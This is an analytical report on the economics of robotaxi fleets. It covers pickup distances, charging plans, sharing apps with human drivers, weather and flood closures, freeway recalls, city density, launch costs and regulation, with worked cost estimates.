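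Waymo has expanded its territory along with its fleet, and adding suburbs can cancel out the shorter pickup drives that come from adding cars. In California, the average drive to a pickup fell from 1.07 miles in January 2024 to 0.75 in February 2025, then rose to 1.03 by June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's data. The third-quarter estimate is about 1.2 miles.

Very small fleets have the most to gain from growth. Zoox's cars in California were empty for 74.9% of their miles in January 2026 and 56.7% in June, by Platform Aeronaut's count. Its rides more than doubled over that period, and empty driving fell from 4.9 to 3.2 miles per ride.

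Deliveries could fill quiet hours. If a delivery requires 8.5 miles of driving, a base-case car's running costs are about $4.25, so a $7 fee would leave $2.75 towards fixed costs the operator has to pay anyway. But someone has to load and unload the parcel. Paying a person $3 to do this would eliminate the gain, so deliveries make most sense when the shop loads the parcel and the customer unloads it.

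Pooled rides, in which strangers share a car, can save more. Two separate five-mile rides cost the base-case operator $20.38. If one car can serve both parties with a mile's detour and no extra empty driving, the cost falls to about $11.39. At a normal fare of $15 each, the operator would make more money by pooling the rides as long as the discount for sharing was below 30%. But it is hard to find two people who are going the same way at the same time and are willing to share. Abdelhalim reports an average of about 1.4 passengers per Waymo ride and cites research suggesting that removing the driver won't make people more willing to share.

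### When should a car charge?

Charging also takes cars off the road. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that a Jaguar driving continuously in a city would drain its battery in about six hours. A depot visit then takes about an hour, including cleaning and checks.

In the imaginary town, an operator could charge all 100 cars between midnight and 6 a.m. with 17 chargers and lose no rides. A car that has to charge at 5 p.m. misses two rides, so cars that have been busy since morning may need a top-up in the early afternoon, even if their batteries aren't low yet.

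After dropping off a passenger, a robotaxi can wait, drive empty to a busier area (known as repositioning) or go to the depot to charge. The choice is harder when the depot is far from the busiest streets. A car that repositions downtown with a low battery may give only one ride before making the long trip back to the depot, while a fully charged car can stay downtown for hours.

Afèche and colleagues used a simplified model of 7,000 robotaxis in Manhattan and a depot in Queens. They took demand and fares from 2025 Uber and Lyft trip records and kept each car between 20% and 80% charge. They compared the most profitable plan when dispatchers consider each car's charge with plans that don't take charge into account until a car falls to 20%.

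| Monday hours | Gain in profit | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 p.m. | At least 10.5% | About $13,000 |
| Midnight–6 a.m. | At least 30.1% | About $6,100 |

In the best plan, cars in uptown districts near the depot charge early, while cars downtown keep working until their batteries fall to 20%. Cars with low batteries also avoid repositioning far from the depot. A few simple rules like these captured 83% of the benefit.

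Afèche and colleagues estimate the gain at about $64 million a year, or roughly $9,100 per car. At base-case mileage, that is 31 cents per paid mile, about twice the cost of remote assistance. An actual operator would probably gain much less, because its dispatchers surely already take some account of battery charge. The model also assumes steady demand within each six-hour period and no queues at the depot.

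Even with the best plan, the fleet could serve only 69.6% of demand in the evening peak. Cars spent 25.8% of their time repositioning, but this fell to 4.3% when the operator could choose rides by destination. Such an operator would rarely send cars to places where they couldn't find another passenger, so people in those places would struggle to get a ride.

The depot also needs enough chargers. The best plan had about 1,000 cars charging at once, or 14% of the fleet. Building more depots increased profits, but each one added less than the last.

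### Should robotaxis share an app with human drivers?

Uber argues that human drivers are the best way to handle peak demand because they can take a break when demand falls (Constellation Research, *Uber outlines its autonomous vehicle plan*). It made the same argument against robotaxi-only rivals when it reported its fourth-quarter 2025 results to investors (MBI Deep Dives, *The Fleet Owners' Push for Aggregating Demand*).

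The imaginary town supports Uber's argument about cost. Suppose 75 robotaxis serve 1,800 rides and human drivers take the other 100, at the average driver pay of $15.78 a trip. This mixed fleet still serves everyone, at an average cost of $8.03 per ride, about 7% less than the $8.65 for 100 robotaxis.

Using human drivers from 5 to 7 p.m. depends on enough of them turning up for a short shift. At one and a half rides an hour each, the town would need about 33 drivers, each earning around $47 for the shift. Many might not bother if robotaxis had taken the rest of the day's work. The operator could offer them more, up to $27.58 a ride, before extra robotaxis became cheaper. In a working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review, Castro, Gao and Martin warn that a badly managed transition could give riders poorer service and drivers lower incomes.

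PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides* also reports Uber's claim that robotaxis have increased total demand in Austin and Atlanta, rather than just replacing trips by human drivers. If that is right, drivers may keep more of their work than the example implies, though Uber has an obvious interest in saying so.

Waymo nevertheless plans to end its exclusive arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 and let riders book through its own app. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the arrangement a "crapshoot" because customers who open Uber don't know whether they will get a Waymo. She said riders want a consistent service from a single app and that Waymo wants a direct relationship with them. By Herger's figures, the two cities have just over 500 of Waymo's cars, about an eighth of the fleet.

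Waymo can benefit from human drivers without sharing an app with them. If its cars are busy at 6 p.m., riders can open Uber instead, as they already do in San Francisco. Waymo loses those fares, but it doesn't have to buy cars that would be useful for only two hours a day. The risk is that riders get used to checking Uber first.

Commission is a strong reason for Waymo to keep its own app. Uber's platform fee averages about 22% of the fare, though Waymo's terms may be very different. At that rate, the operator with 75 cars would give up $3.30 on each $15 ride, or $5,940 a day. To make up the difference, Uber would have to bring it about 730 extra rides a day outside the rush, raising its daily total by 41%. This ignores the cost of running a separate app, but the commission is large enough that an operator with plenty of loyal riders would probably do better without Uber. A newcomer with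 few customers has more reason to accept Uber's terms.

Uber is also asking regulators to favour mixed networks. Its policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) calls for a gradual transition in which drivers and robotaxis work side by side. In passages that MBI Deep Dives quotes, Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, most of whom work part-time, and warns that a rapid switch would leave many drivers without enough support. But if mixed networks became compulsory, Waymo would have to put its cars on an app like Uber's or hire human drivers.

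## What do bad weather and other stoppages cost?

A robotaxi also stands idle when its operator stops the service. In November 2026, storms led Waymo to close its whole San Francisco Bay Area service twice in five days. A base-case car still has fixed costs of $96 on a day it stays in the depot. A few closed days a year hardly matter, but snow, repeated floods or a regulator's order can close a service for weeks.

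### How weather affects a driverless car

Rain leaves drops on a camera's lens, and a wet road at night reflects headlights and hides the painted lines. Fog and dust scatter light, so distant objects lose contrast. Lidar also uses light, and each raindrop or snowflake can reflect part of a pulse, which weakens the echo from a real object and adds false points close to the car. Software can delete most of the false points but can't restore missing echoes.

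Of the car's sensors, radar works best in bad weather. Its wavelength is about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Wet snow or ice on the radar's cover can still block the signal.

Snow also covers lane markings and kerbs, and ploughs push it into banks that don't appear on the car's map. Human drivers follow the ruts left by earlier traffic, even where these cross the painted lanes, so a robotaxi has to determine when to do the same.

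Better sensors can't help with grip, which sets how quickly any car can stop:

> braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × grip × gravity)

Grip here is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The values below are typical ones.

| Surface | Grip | Braking distance from 30 mph | Speed that allows a stop within 38 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 38 feet | 30 mph |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 60 feet | 24 mph |
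| Packed snow | 0.25 | 120 feet | 17 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 300 feet | 11 mph |

A cold battery delivers less energy and charges more slowly, and heating the cabin uses power too. If a car needs 40% more electricity per mile in winter, the cost in the base case rises by about 5 cents per paid mile. The lost working time may matter more, since a battery that can power six hours of city driving in mild weather would last just over four. Hot weather has a similar but smaller effect, because the battery, computer and cabin all need cooling.

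Cameras and lidar can detect floodwater but may not show whether it is two inches or two feet deep, because the water hides the road.

In bad weather, operators heat and wipe the sensors, slow the cars down and, when that isn't enough, suspend service. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was working on snow.

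### The price of a closed day

Suppose closures take away 5% of the base-case car's yearly miles, or about 18 days. The car then drives 47,500 miles instead of 50,000.

- Fixed cost per mile: $35,000 ÷ 47,500 = $0.74, up from $0.70
- Cost per mile driven: $0.74 + $0.50 = $1.24, up from $1.20
- Cost per paid mile: about $2.10, up from $2.04

| Days closed per year | Added cost per mile driven | Added cost per paid mile |
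|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| 18 | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| 30 | $0.06 | $0.11 |
| 60 | $0.14 | $0.23 |
| 90 | $0.23 | $0.39 |

The table includes no running costs while the cars are stopped. Remote assistants and depot staff would probably still be paid, and the assistants alone would add about $13 per car for each closed day. On the other hand, if a car wears out after a certain number of miles, it can make up this year's missed miles later.

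The operator also loses the profit from missed rides. At the flat $15 fare used earlier, a car's 19 daily rides bring in $285 and cost $69 to run, so the operator loses $216 per car each day the service is closed. Over 18 days that comes to about $3,900, or 9% of the car's yearly surplus before central costs, even though the car misses only 5% of its yearly miles.

A slow day costs the operator less than a day with no service. If snow cuts rides by a third and fares stay the same, the operator loses about $72 per car that day.

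### The first winter in Denver

Denver is the first snowy city where Waymo sells driverless rides. The company arrived ten months before it announced driverless operation there in July 2026 (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026), so it had a winter in the city with staff at the wheel. In early August the cars were driverless but carried only employees (9NEWS, *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver*, 2026). Public rides began on 1 September for selected users of the app, with others to follow in stages (Prentzel, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, 2026).

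Denver's first winter of public driverless service has only just begun. The winter of testing could show whether the cars can drive in snow, but not how often Waymo will have to close, because a specialist behind the wheel could take over when a test car hesitated. A driverless car may have to stop and wait for help.

Pony.ai's driverless trial in Zagreb and WeRide's service in the canton of Zurich face a similar test.

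Waymo has little money at risk from snow in Denver for now. It opened there with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Herger. If snow stopped 50 base-case cars for 60 days, their fixed costs would be $288,000. BCG estimated that launching in a city costs $15 million to $30 million, so even a terrible first winter would add little. If snow stopped 1,000 cars for 60 days every year, the fixed costs would be $5.8 million a year.

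### Floods closed more cities than snow did

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless systems.

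The recall did not immediately provide a permanent fix. While working on one, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive. It also closed its San Antonio service in late April and still hadn't reopened it on 22 May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

On 20 May, another empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. The recall filing describes restrictions based on weather and location, although The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* called the incident the failure of a software patch. These restrictions work only if a warning arrives before the flooding. According to Waymo's account in EVwire, the warning came too late in Atlanta because the flood rose faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts.

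An operator that can't trust its cars to recognise a dangerous flood has to suspend service whenever one seems likely. Waymo stopped its Texas service based only on a forecast, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). The closures eventually covered Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Based on September's fleet sizes, those six cities had more than 750 cars, about a fifth of Waymo's total.

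The same problem happened in San Francisco on 18 November, when several Waymos couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back its operations before it paused service across the whole Bay Area, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

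Five days later, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, Waymo stopped service ahead of a week of storms and unusually high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so demand might have been low anyway. Waymo gave no date for reopening (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026). Seawater is a particular danger for electric cars. Local fire officials warned that it can cause delayed battery fires, Focal News reported.

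If Waymo closes early and idles 1,200 cars, it loses about $260,000 a day, or $216 per car. That would replace one or two of its Jaguars, so damage to the cars alone would rarely justify a closure. A stalled robotaxi can also trap a passenger, block an ambulance or prompt another recall, which makes caution more sensible. Waymo could save money by avoiding only the streets that flood, but it would first need to predict them reliably.

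### Two freeway pauses

Waymo's freeway service has had even more trouble with construction zones. The company began offering freeway rides to some passengers around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). It stopped these rides in every market on 21 May 2026, the day after the Atlanta flood.

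Waymo's cars entered closed work zones around Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area, the newspaper reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

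Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways at the end of July. It kept running on city streets throughout, so California's ride counts give some idea of how many rides depend on freeway access.

| Period in 2026 | Freeways | California rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| April | Open | 330,400 at the peak |
| June | Closed | About 315,000 |
| July and August | Closed in July, then a gradual return | About 288,000 |
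| September | Access largely restored | About 357,000 |

Rides fell 13% from April's peak to the July–August average, then passed that peak in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, but the pause may not explain all of it. Growth had already slowed before May, and the July–August average includes a month when freeways were reopening. California's approval of a larger service area may also have helped increase rides in September.

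If the freeway pause caused the whole dip, Waymo provided about 440,000 fewer rides between June and August than it would have at April's peak rate. At $15 a ride, less running costs, that is a loss of around $5 million, or $26 a day for each of its roughly 2,100 cars in California. The loss per ride may be higher, because freeway trips, such as those to San Francisco's airport, tend to be longer and more expensive. Even so, pausing freeway trips costs far less than closing the service.

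California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, one day short of a year after the service began. The department cited the May incidents and said earlier corrective measures had failed to prevent new ones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The nationwide pause that followed affected five metropolitan areas.

Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It was still developing the fix for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. California wants proof that the cars reliably respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before driverless freeway service can resume. Potter reports that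 the department has set no timetable, although Waymo can keep testing on freeways with staff behind the wheel.

The first pause lasted about ten weeks, far longer than the day or two a storm takes to pass. An operator planning to earn money from airport trips therefore needs to allow for the chance that a regulator will close the quickest route.

### The power cut in San Francisco

The December 2025 power cut closed Waymo's San Francisco service at about 6 p.m. on the last Saturday before Christmas. In the imaginary town used earlier, 35% of the day's rides come after 6 p.m., so an evening closure would cost about $76 per car. That is several times what Waymo would have paid to tow the cars that couldn't drive away by themselves.

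A longer power cut would also stop the depots from charging cars. Petrol taxis could keep working, but an electric fleet would have to stop within hours unless it had chargers outside the affected area or large backup batteries.

### Riders in the rain

Demand for taxis often rises in bad weather. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain and Other Labor Supply Lessons from Cab Drivers*, Farber (2015) used New York taxi trip records from 2009 to 2013 to show that drivers spent more of each hour with a passenger when it rained, but earned about the same because traffic was slower. About 7% fewer taxis were on the street when it rained.

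Farber found that rain didn't raise taxi drivers' hourly earnings, which leaves little support for the older theory that they stop early on rainy days because they reach their daily earnings target sooner. A simpler explanation is that driving in bad weather is unpleasant and fares were no higher when it rained.

A robotaxi fleet could serve those riders because it has no drivers who prefer to stay home. But Farber's results also suggest that a rainy day won't bring many more rides per car. Most of the extra income would have to come from higher fares, which an app can charge but New York's metered taxis couldn't. If a base-case car gives its usual 19 rides at fares 30% above normal, closing for the day costs $302 per car instead of $216. At that rate, 18 stormy days would cost about $5,400 per car.

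Closures can also reduce ridership on dry days. If riders get used to another service and rides fall 5% for the rest of the year, the base-case operator loses another $3,750 per car, almost as much as it loses on the closed days at normal fares.

Riders can keep Uber or Lyft on their phones as a backup for free. Someone who took two average Uber rides on each of 18 days when the robotaxi service was closed would pay $886, or about $1,770 if bad weather doubled the fare. Either amount is probably less than the yearly cost of keeping a spare car. But a household that can't count on finding an Uber in a storm may keep the car anyway, and then it has less reason to pay for a robotaxi on other days.

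The recovery in September suggests that most riders came back after the freeway pause, or that new ones replaced them. But riders could still take a Waymo on city streets during the pause. San Antonio's closure, which lasted about a month, would be a better test of whether riders return after losing the service, but California's ride counts don't cover it.

Closures are easier on riders when robotaxis share an app with human drivers. When Waymo closed in Austin and Atlanta in May, people who opened Uber could still book a human driver. Once Waymo moves its service in those cities to its own app in 2028, its customers will have to go to a competitor whenever it closes for a storm.

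## Which cities can support a service?

A shortage of nearby riders raises the cost of every robotaxi trip, while bad weather stops service for only a few days a year. Waymo's cars in California may give about twice as many rides a day as its cars elsewhere, probably partly because more people want rides in each square mile.

### Density and pickup distance

If n free cars per square mile are scattered at random, the nearest one is on average 0.5 ÷ √n miles from a rider. This is the rule used earlier for fleet size, and it follows from the probability that no free car is within r miles of the rider, e^(−πnr²). The rule gives the straight-line distance, and the drive on a street grid is about 27% longer on average.

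A base-case car has fixed costs of about $4 an hour, even while it waits for a request. The waiting cost per ride is therefore $4 × n divided by the number of requests per square mile per hour, where n is the number of waiting cars per square mile. The table compares a dense core, where traffic moves at 15 mph, with a suburb, where it moves at 25 mph.

| | Core | Suburb, same free cars | Suburb, fewer free cars |
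|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per square mile per hour | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free cars per square mile | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Drive to the pickup | 0.64 miles | 0.64 miles | 2.5 miles |
| Average wait | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Cost of waiting cars, per ride | $0.50 | $8.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost of the drive to the pickup | $0.49 | $0.42 | $1.68 |
| Total per ride | $0.99 | $8.42 | $2.18 |

A suburban operator would choose something like the option in the last column. Low density then adds only $1.19 to the cost of a ride, which a $15 fare could cover. The longer wait may be a bigger problem than the added cost. One suburban rider in ten would be more than 10 minutes from the nearest free car, and most of these people have their own car parked outside.

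Thin coverage can also break down when demand jumps. If a cinema empties and 20 people request rides, cars have to come from far away and spend longer driving empty. That leaves fewer free cars nearby, so the next rider waits even longer. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) shows that when an app always sends the nearest car, the same area can settle into either short pickup times or very long ones. It examines a maximum pickup distance as a remedy, so an operator may serve more people overall by refusing the farthest requests.

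Guan and Bao (2024), in *Does e-hailing perform better than on-street searching?*, found that booking by app can make better use of a taxi fleet than street hailing where vehicles are sparse, and that longer trips increase its advantage. But Uber has the same advantage in the suburbs as robotaxis do.

### Trip length, depots and trains

Longer trips spread the empty miles over more paid ones. If every ride involves three empty miles, the base-case car costs $3.00 per paid mile on a two-mile trip and $1.56 on a ten-mile trip. The longer trip is this cheap only if the car can find another passenger near the drop-off. If it has to drive the ten miles back empty, the cost rises to $2.40 per paid mile.

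Airports are valuable to robotaxi services because the trips are long and a car can usually find a passenger for the ride back. Waymo began serving San Antonio's airport when it opened its service in the city to everyone in October 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026). Pony.ai is the only company selling driverless rides at Shenzhen's airport, according to its third-quarter filing.

Street layout also affects pickup times. A car half a mile away is a short drive on a grid, but it may have to take a longer route if a river or a one-way system is in between.

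An operator also needs somewhere to park and charge its cars. At 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, 1,000 base-case cars use about 55 megawatt-hours a day. Charging them all in six quiet hours would take about 9 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 7,500 American homes. A service might therefore be slow to open in a city with cheap land but no spare grid capacity.

The base case allows $2,000 a year for parking. If a space downtown costs $600 a month, the cost per paid mile rises by 18 cents. Moving the depot five miles out adds ten empty miles a day, which costs about 6 cents per paid mile in electricity and wear, so a cheaper site farther out would usually cost less overall. But expensive parking also helps the operator by giving residents a reason not to own a car.

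Public transport also competes with robotaxis for some trips, but it lets people live without a car, and those people sometimes need a ride. According to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, the Active Transportation Alliance, which campaigns for walking, cycling and transit, thinks driverless cars could fill gaps on Chicago's South and West sides, where some stretches have no trains or buses. Those trips would help residents, but long gaps in public transport can also be a sign that an area has too few riders for a service to be profitable.

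### Choosing the streets

An operator has to decide which streets to open as well as which cities. Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Their model represents a city as a network of road segments, each with a length, a travel time, a capacity and a cost of preparing it for driverless cars. The operator chooses which segments to prepare and which passengers to carry along them:

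> maximise the total profit from passenger trips, subject to:
> - cost of prepared roads ≤ infrastructure budget
> - hours spent carrying passengers ≤ hours the fleet can provide
> - traffic on each road ≤ its capacity, or zero if the road is unprepared

No passenger's route may exceed a set travel time, and the operator can't carry more people than want to travel.

Li and Zardini applied the model to Manhattan, using a map of about 7,000 one-way road segments and city taxi records from May 2024, which contain about 200,000 trips a day. In the main example, the operator had $600,000 for roads and 16,000 vehicle-hours a day. Supplying those hours would take about 2,400 cars as busy as Waymo's in California.

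They then varied both budgets and found three regimes:

- **Too few cars:** preparing more streets adds little profit, because no cars are available to use them.
- **Too few streets:** adding cars does little, because they can't reach more passengers.
- **Full roads:** with plenty of both, road capacity limits profit.

An operator has to expand its fleet and its service area together. A city that caps the number of robotaxis would also limit how much an operator could gain from a larger service area.

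The best network left out many local streets and hardly changed from day to day. More than 90% of the segments that appeared in any of the 31 daily plans appeared in over 25 of them. Li and Zardini also tried limiting left turns, a common cause of crashes at junctions. A tight limit sharply reduced trips and profit, so an operator whose cars avoid difficult turns may lose a lot of business.

The model probably makes a sparse network look better than it is. The taxi records give only a zone for each pickup and drop-off, so every trip in the model starts and ends at one of 63 points, while real riders live on side streets that the plan doesn't cover. The model also leaves out waiting times and empty driving, and assumes that an operator could win any of Manhattan's taxi trips. Waymo's rising empty mileage in California suggests that a shortage of riders can limit profit well before the roads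 fill up.

### Waymo's cities

The table uses Bloomberg's estimates of fleets and service areas at the start of September 2026, as Herger reports them. Most of these estimates are minimums. The last column assumes that a quarter of the cars are available.

| Area | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile | Miles to the nearest free car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
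| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Miami | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Nashville | 100 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Houston | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Orlando | 50 | 60 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa each had dozens of cars in 50 to 60 square miles.

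Los Angeles has the densest fleet despite its sprawl because Waymo serves only a small part of the city. Low average density therefore doesn't rule a city out if the operator can find a busy enough area within it.

The number of rides varies more than the number of cars. In September, California had about 51,000 rides a day across about 500 square miles, or roughly 100 per square mile. The rough estimate of 143,000 rides a week elsewhere works out to about 19 a day per square mile. Phoenix's huge service area lowers that average, but even the smaller areas have far fewer cars per square mile than California.

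In late October, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five of these markets. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles area now reaches Torrance, San Diego's reaches La Jolla, and coverage in eastern Orlando nearly doubled. Before the expansion, the five markets had about 3.7 cars per square mile. Waymo would need roughly 900 more cars to keep that density. Without them, the average pickup would be about 18% longer, although the new areas also make more trips possible.

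Tesla has opened larger areas with fewer cars. Lambert notes that its Houston zone alone covered about 250 square miles by late October. Tesla would need about 600 cars there, nearly half its fleet, to match Waymo's national average of 2.4 cars per square mile.

### China, Europe and the Gulf

A low-fare city can still support a service if the cars are cheap. Suppose a Chinese operator pays $28,000 for a car, as Baidu does for its RT6, along with $4,000 a year for insurance and parking and 25 cents a mile in running costs. At base-case mileage, a 4.25-mile ride costs $3.39, compared with $8.66 for the American car. (The insurance, parking and running costs are guesses, chosen to reflect lower Chinese prices.)

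| | American base case | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $100,000 | $28,000 |
| Fare per ride | $15 | $5 |
| Cost per ride | $8.66 | $3.39 |
| Yearly surplus at 19 rides a day | $44,000 | $11,200 |
| Surplus as a share of the car's price | 44% | 40% |

The Chinese car and the American car are almost equally good investments, but four Chinese cars contribute only as much towards research and head office costs as one American car. A Chinese company therefore needs a much larger fleet at home, or some customers who pay more.

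Pony.ai is trying both. Its joined zone in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles), slightly more than Waymo's Bay Area service did in September. Joining zones lets riders travel between them as well as within them. If two separate zones each contain 100 possible stops, riders can choose from 19,800 trips (9,900 in each zone). Connecting the zones raises the total to 39,800. Many of the extra trips are too long to be popular, but spare cars in one zone can also serve the other.

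Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 cars in 20 cities by the end of 2026, an average of 175 per city. BCG's break-even fleet of 15,000 to 20,000 cars in 10 to 15 cities implies an average of at least 1,000 per city, so many of Pony.ai's cities will be at an early stage for years.

Abroad, the company is concentrating on places with higher fares, including London and Manchester, and is negotiating plans for more than 4,000 cars. At $15 a ride, the $28,000 car would earn about $62,000 a year, assuming the same running, insurance and parking costs as in the American base case.

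So far this is mostly a plan. Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb drove just over 200,000 kilometres between 8 April and 31 October, about as far as five base-case cars would. European rules may also offset much of the gain, as P3 Group's German estimate suggested.

Gulf cities, where WeRide and Baidu already operate, seem easier to serve in some ways. Dubai and Abu Dhabi have wide modern roads and little rain, and their taxi fares are higher than Guangzhou's. But many taxi drivers in the Gulf are migrants on modest pay, so removing the driver saves less than it would in London.

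### The cost of a new city

Opening a city gets faster with practice. Waymo gave its first public rides in Denver about a year after arriving there, while BCG allows up to two years. The last steps are even quicker. In early July 2026, Waymo announced the end of human supervision in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In early September it opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to selected riders, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). San Diego and Tampa were open to everyone by mid-October, 14 weeks after the announcement. Las Vegas was not part of the September launch, so the pace varies by city.

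Faster launches probably cost less. If an operator tests 25 cars for 16 hours a day, with one specialist per car at $35 an hour, it spends about $5.1 million a year on their time. Cutting a year-long test to six months would save about $2.6 million. Software that already handles similar cities should also need less local work.

Other costs won't fall as quickly. Before opening a new area, Waymo has to build charging sites, update its maps, set up remote support and decide where to station its cars, according to 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026). Extending an existing service is cheaper because the nearest depot may have room for more cars.

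The launch cost sets a minimum size for a city:

> smallest viable fleet = yearly launch cost ÷ yearly surplus per car

At a flat fare of $15, a base-case car with 19 rides a day has a surplus of about $44,000 a year. With 11 rides a day, which is the estimate for Waymo's cars outside California, the surplus is about $10,700. The table spreads the launch cost over five years without interest.

| Launch cost | Cars needed at 19 rides a day | Cars needed at 11 rides a day |
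|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 91 | 373 |
| $10 million | 45 | 186 |
| $5 million | 23 | 93 |

A small city has room for fewer cars, and each one may be less busy. Cheaper launches would therefore help small cities far more than they would help San Francisco.

### Permission to operate

Laws keep robotaxis out of some of the best markets. Manhattan has 200,000 taxi trips a day, nearly three times as many as Waymo provides nationwide, but no company may run driverless cars anywhere in New York State. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into pilots, for which each company would pay $1 million. She dropped the plan in February 2026 after opposition from unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Waymo's permit to test in New York City with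 human drivers has since expired. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) also points to opposition from the mayor and the taxi industry.

The fee would have been a small part of a $20 million launch. Waymo also spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026. If it had 2,400 cars in Manhattan, each with an annual surplus of $44,000, it would earn back the lobbying money in about four days. Waymo can easily afford to keep lobbying, but it can't plan depots or order cars for a city that may stay closed for another decade.

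In Illinois, a bill from State Representative Kam Buckner would allow tests of self-driving cars only in counties with more than a million residents (in practice, Chicago's Cook County) and in four counties farther south (Miller (2026), in *Buckner on Giannoulias’ self-driving car concerns*). Buckner also wants to study how the cars could work with public transport (Malevska (2026), in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*). In mid-November the bill was still in a House committee. Waymo has been spending money to map Chicago with human drivers since February, though lawmakers haven't allowed it to launch there.

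The Service Employees International Union, which opposes the Illinois bill, estimates that each driverless car replaces about four drivers. Uber gives the same estimate for California. At one and a half rides an hour, 19 rides a day would take about 89 hours of work a week, or about 22 hours for each of four part-time drivers.

Organised drivers have already blocked a plan to legalise driverless ride-hailing in Massachusetts. Governor Maura Healey's administration dropped the provision after meeting labour leaders, including some from a union that represents more than 70,000 drivers (Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). Robotaxis are more profitable where drivers are paid more, but if strong unions help to raise that pay, the cities where operators would save the most may also be the hardest to enter.

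In August 2026, a single approval from California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The commission took almost seven months to decide and asked Waymo for more detail about unaccompanied children and power cuts. The approval covers driving at all road speeds and in rain, fog and hail, but not in widespread snow or ice.

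Germany allows driverless services, but its supervision rules make them more expensive. Waymo announced in August that it would start mapping and testing there with specialist drivers (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Letting each supervisor cover more cars later could matter as much as the permit.

### A few dozen cities or most urban areas?

At a $15 fare, a base-case car breaks even at about 8.4 rides a day, excluding launch and central costs. With 1.7 cars per square mile, Waymo's average outside California, an area needs about 15 rides per square mile a day. American urban areas average roughly 2,500 people per square mile, so residents would need to average only about two robotaxi rides a year, which seems achievable in most urban areas.

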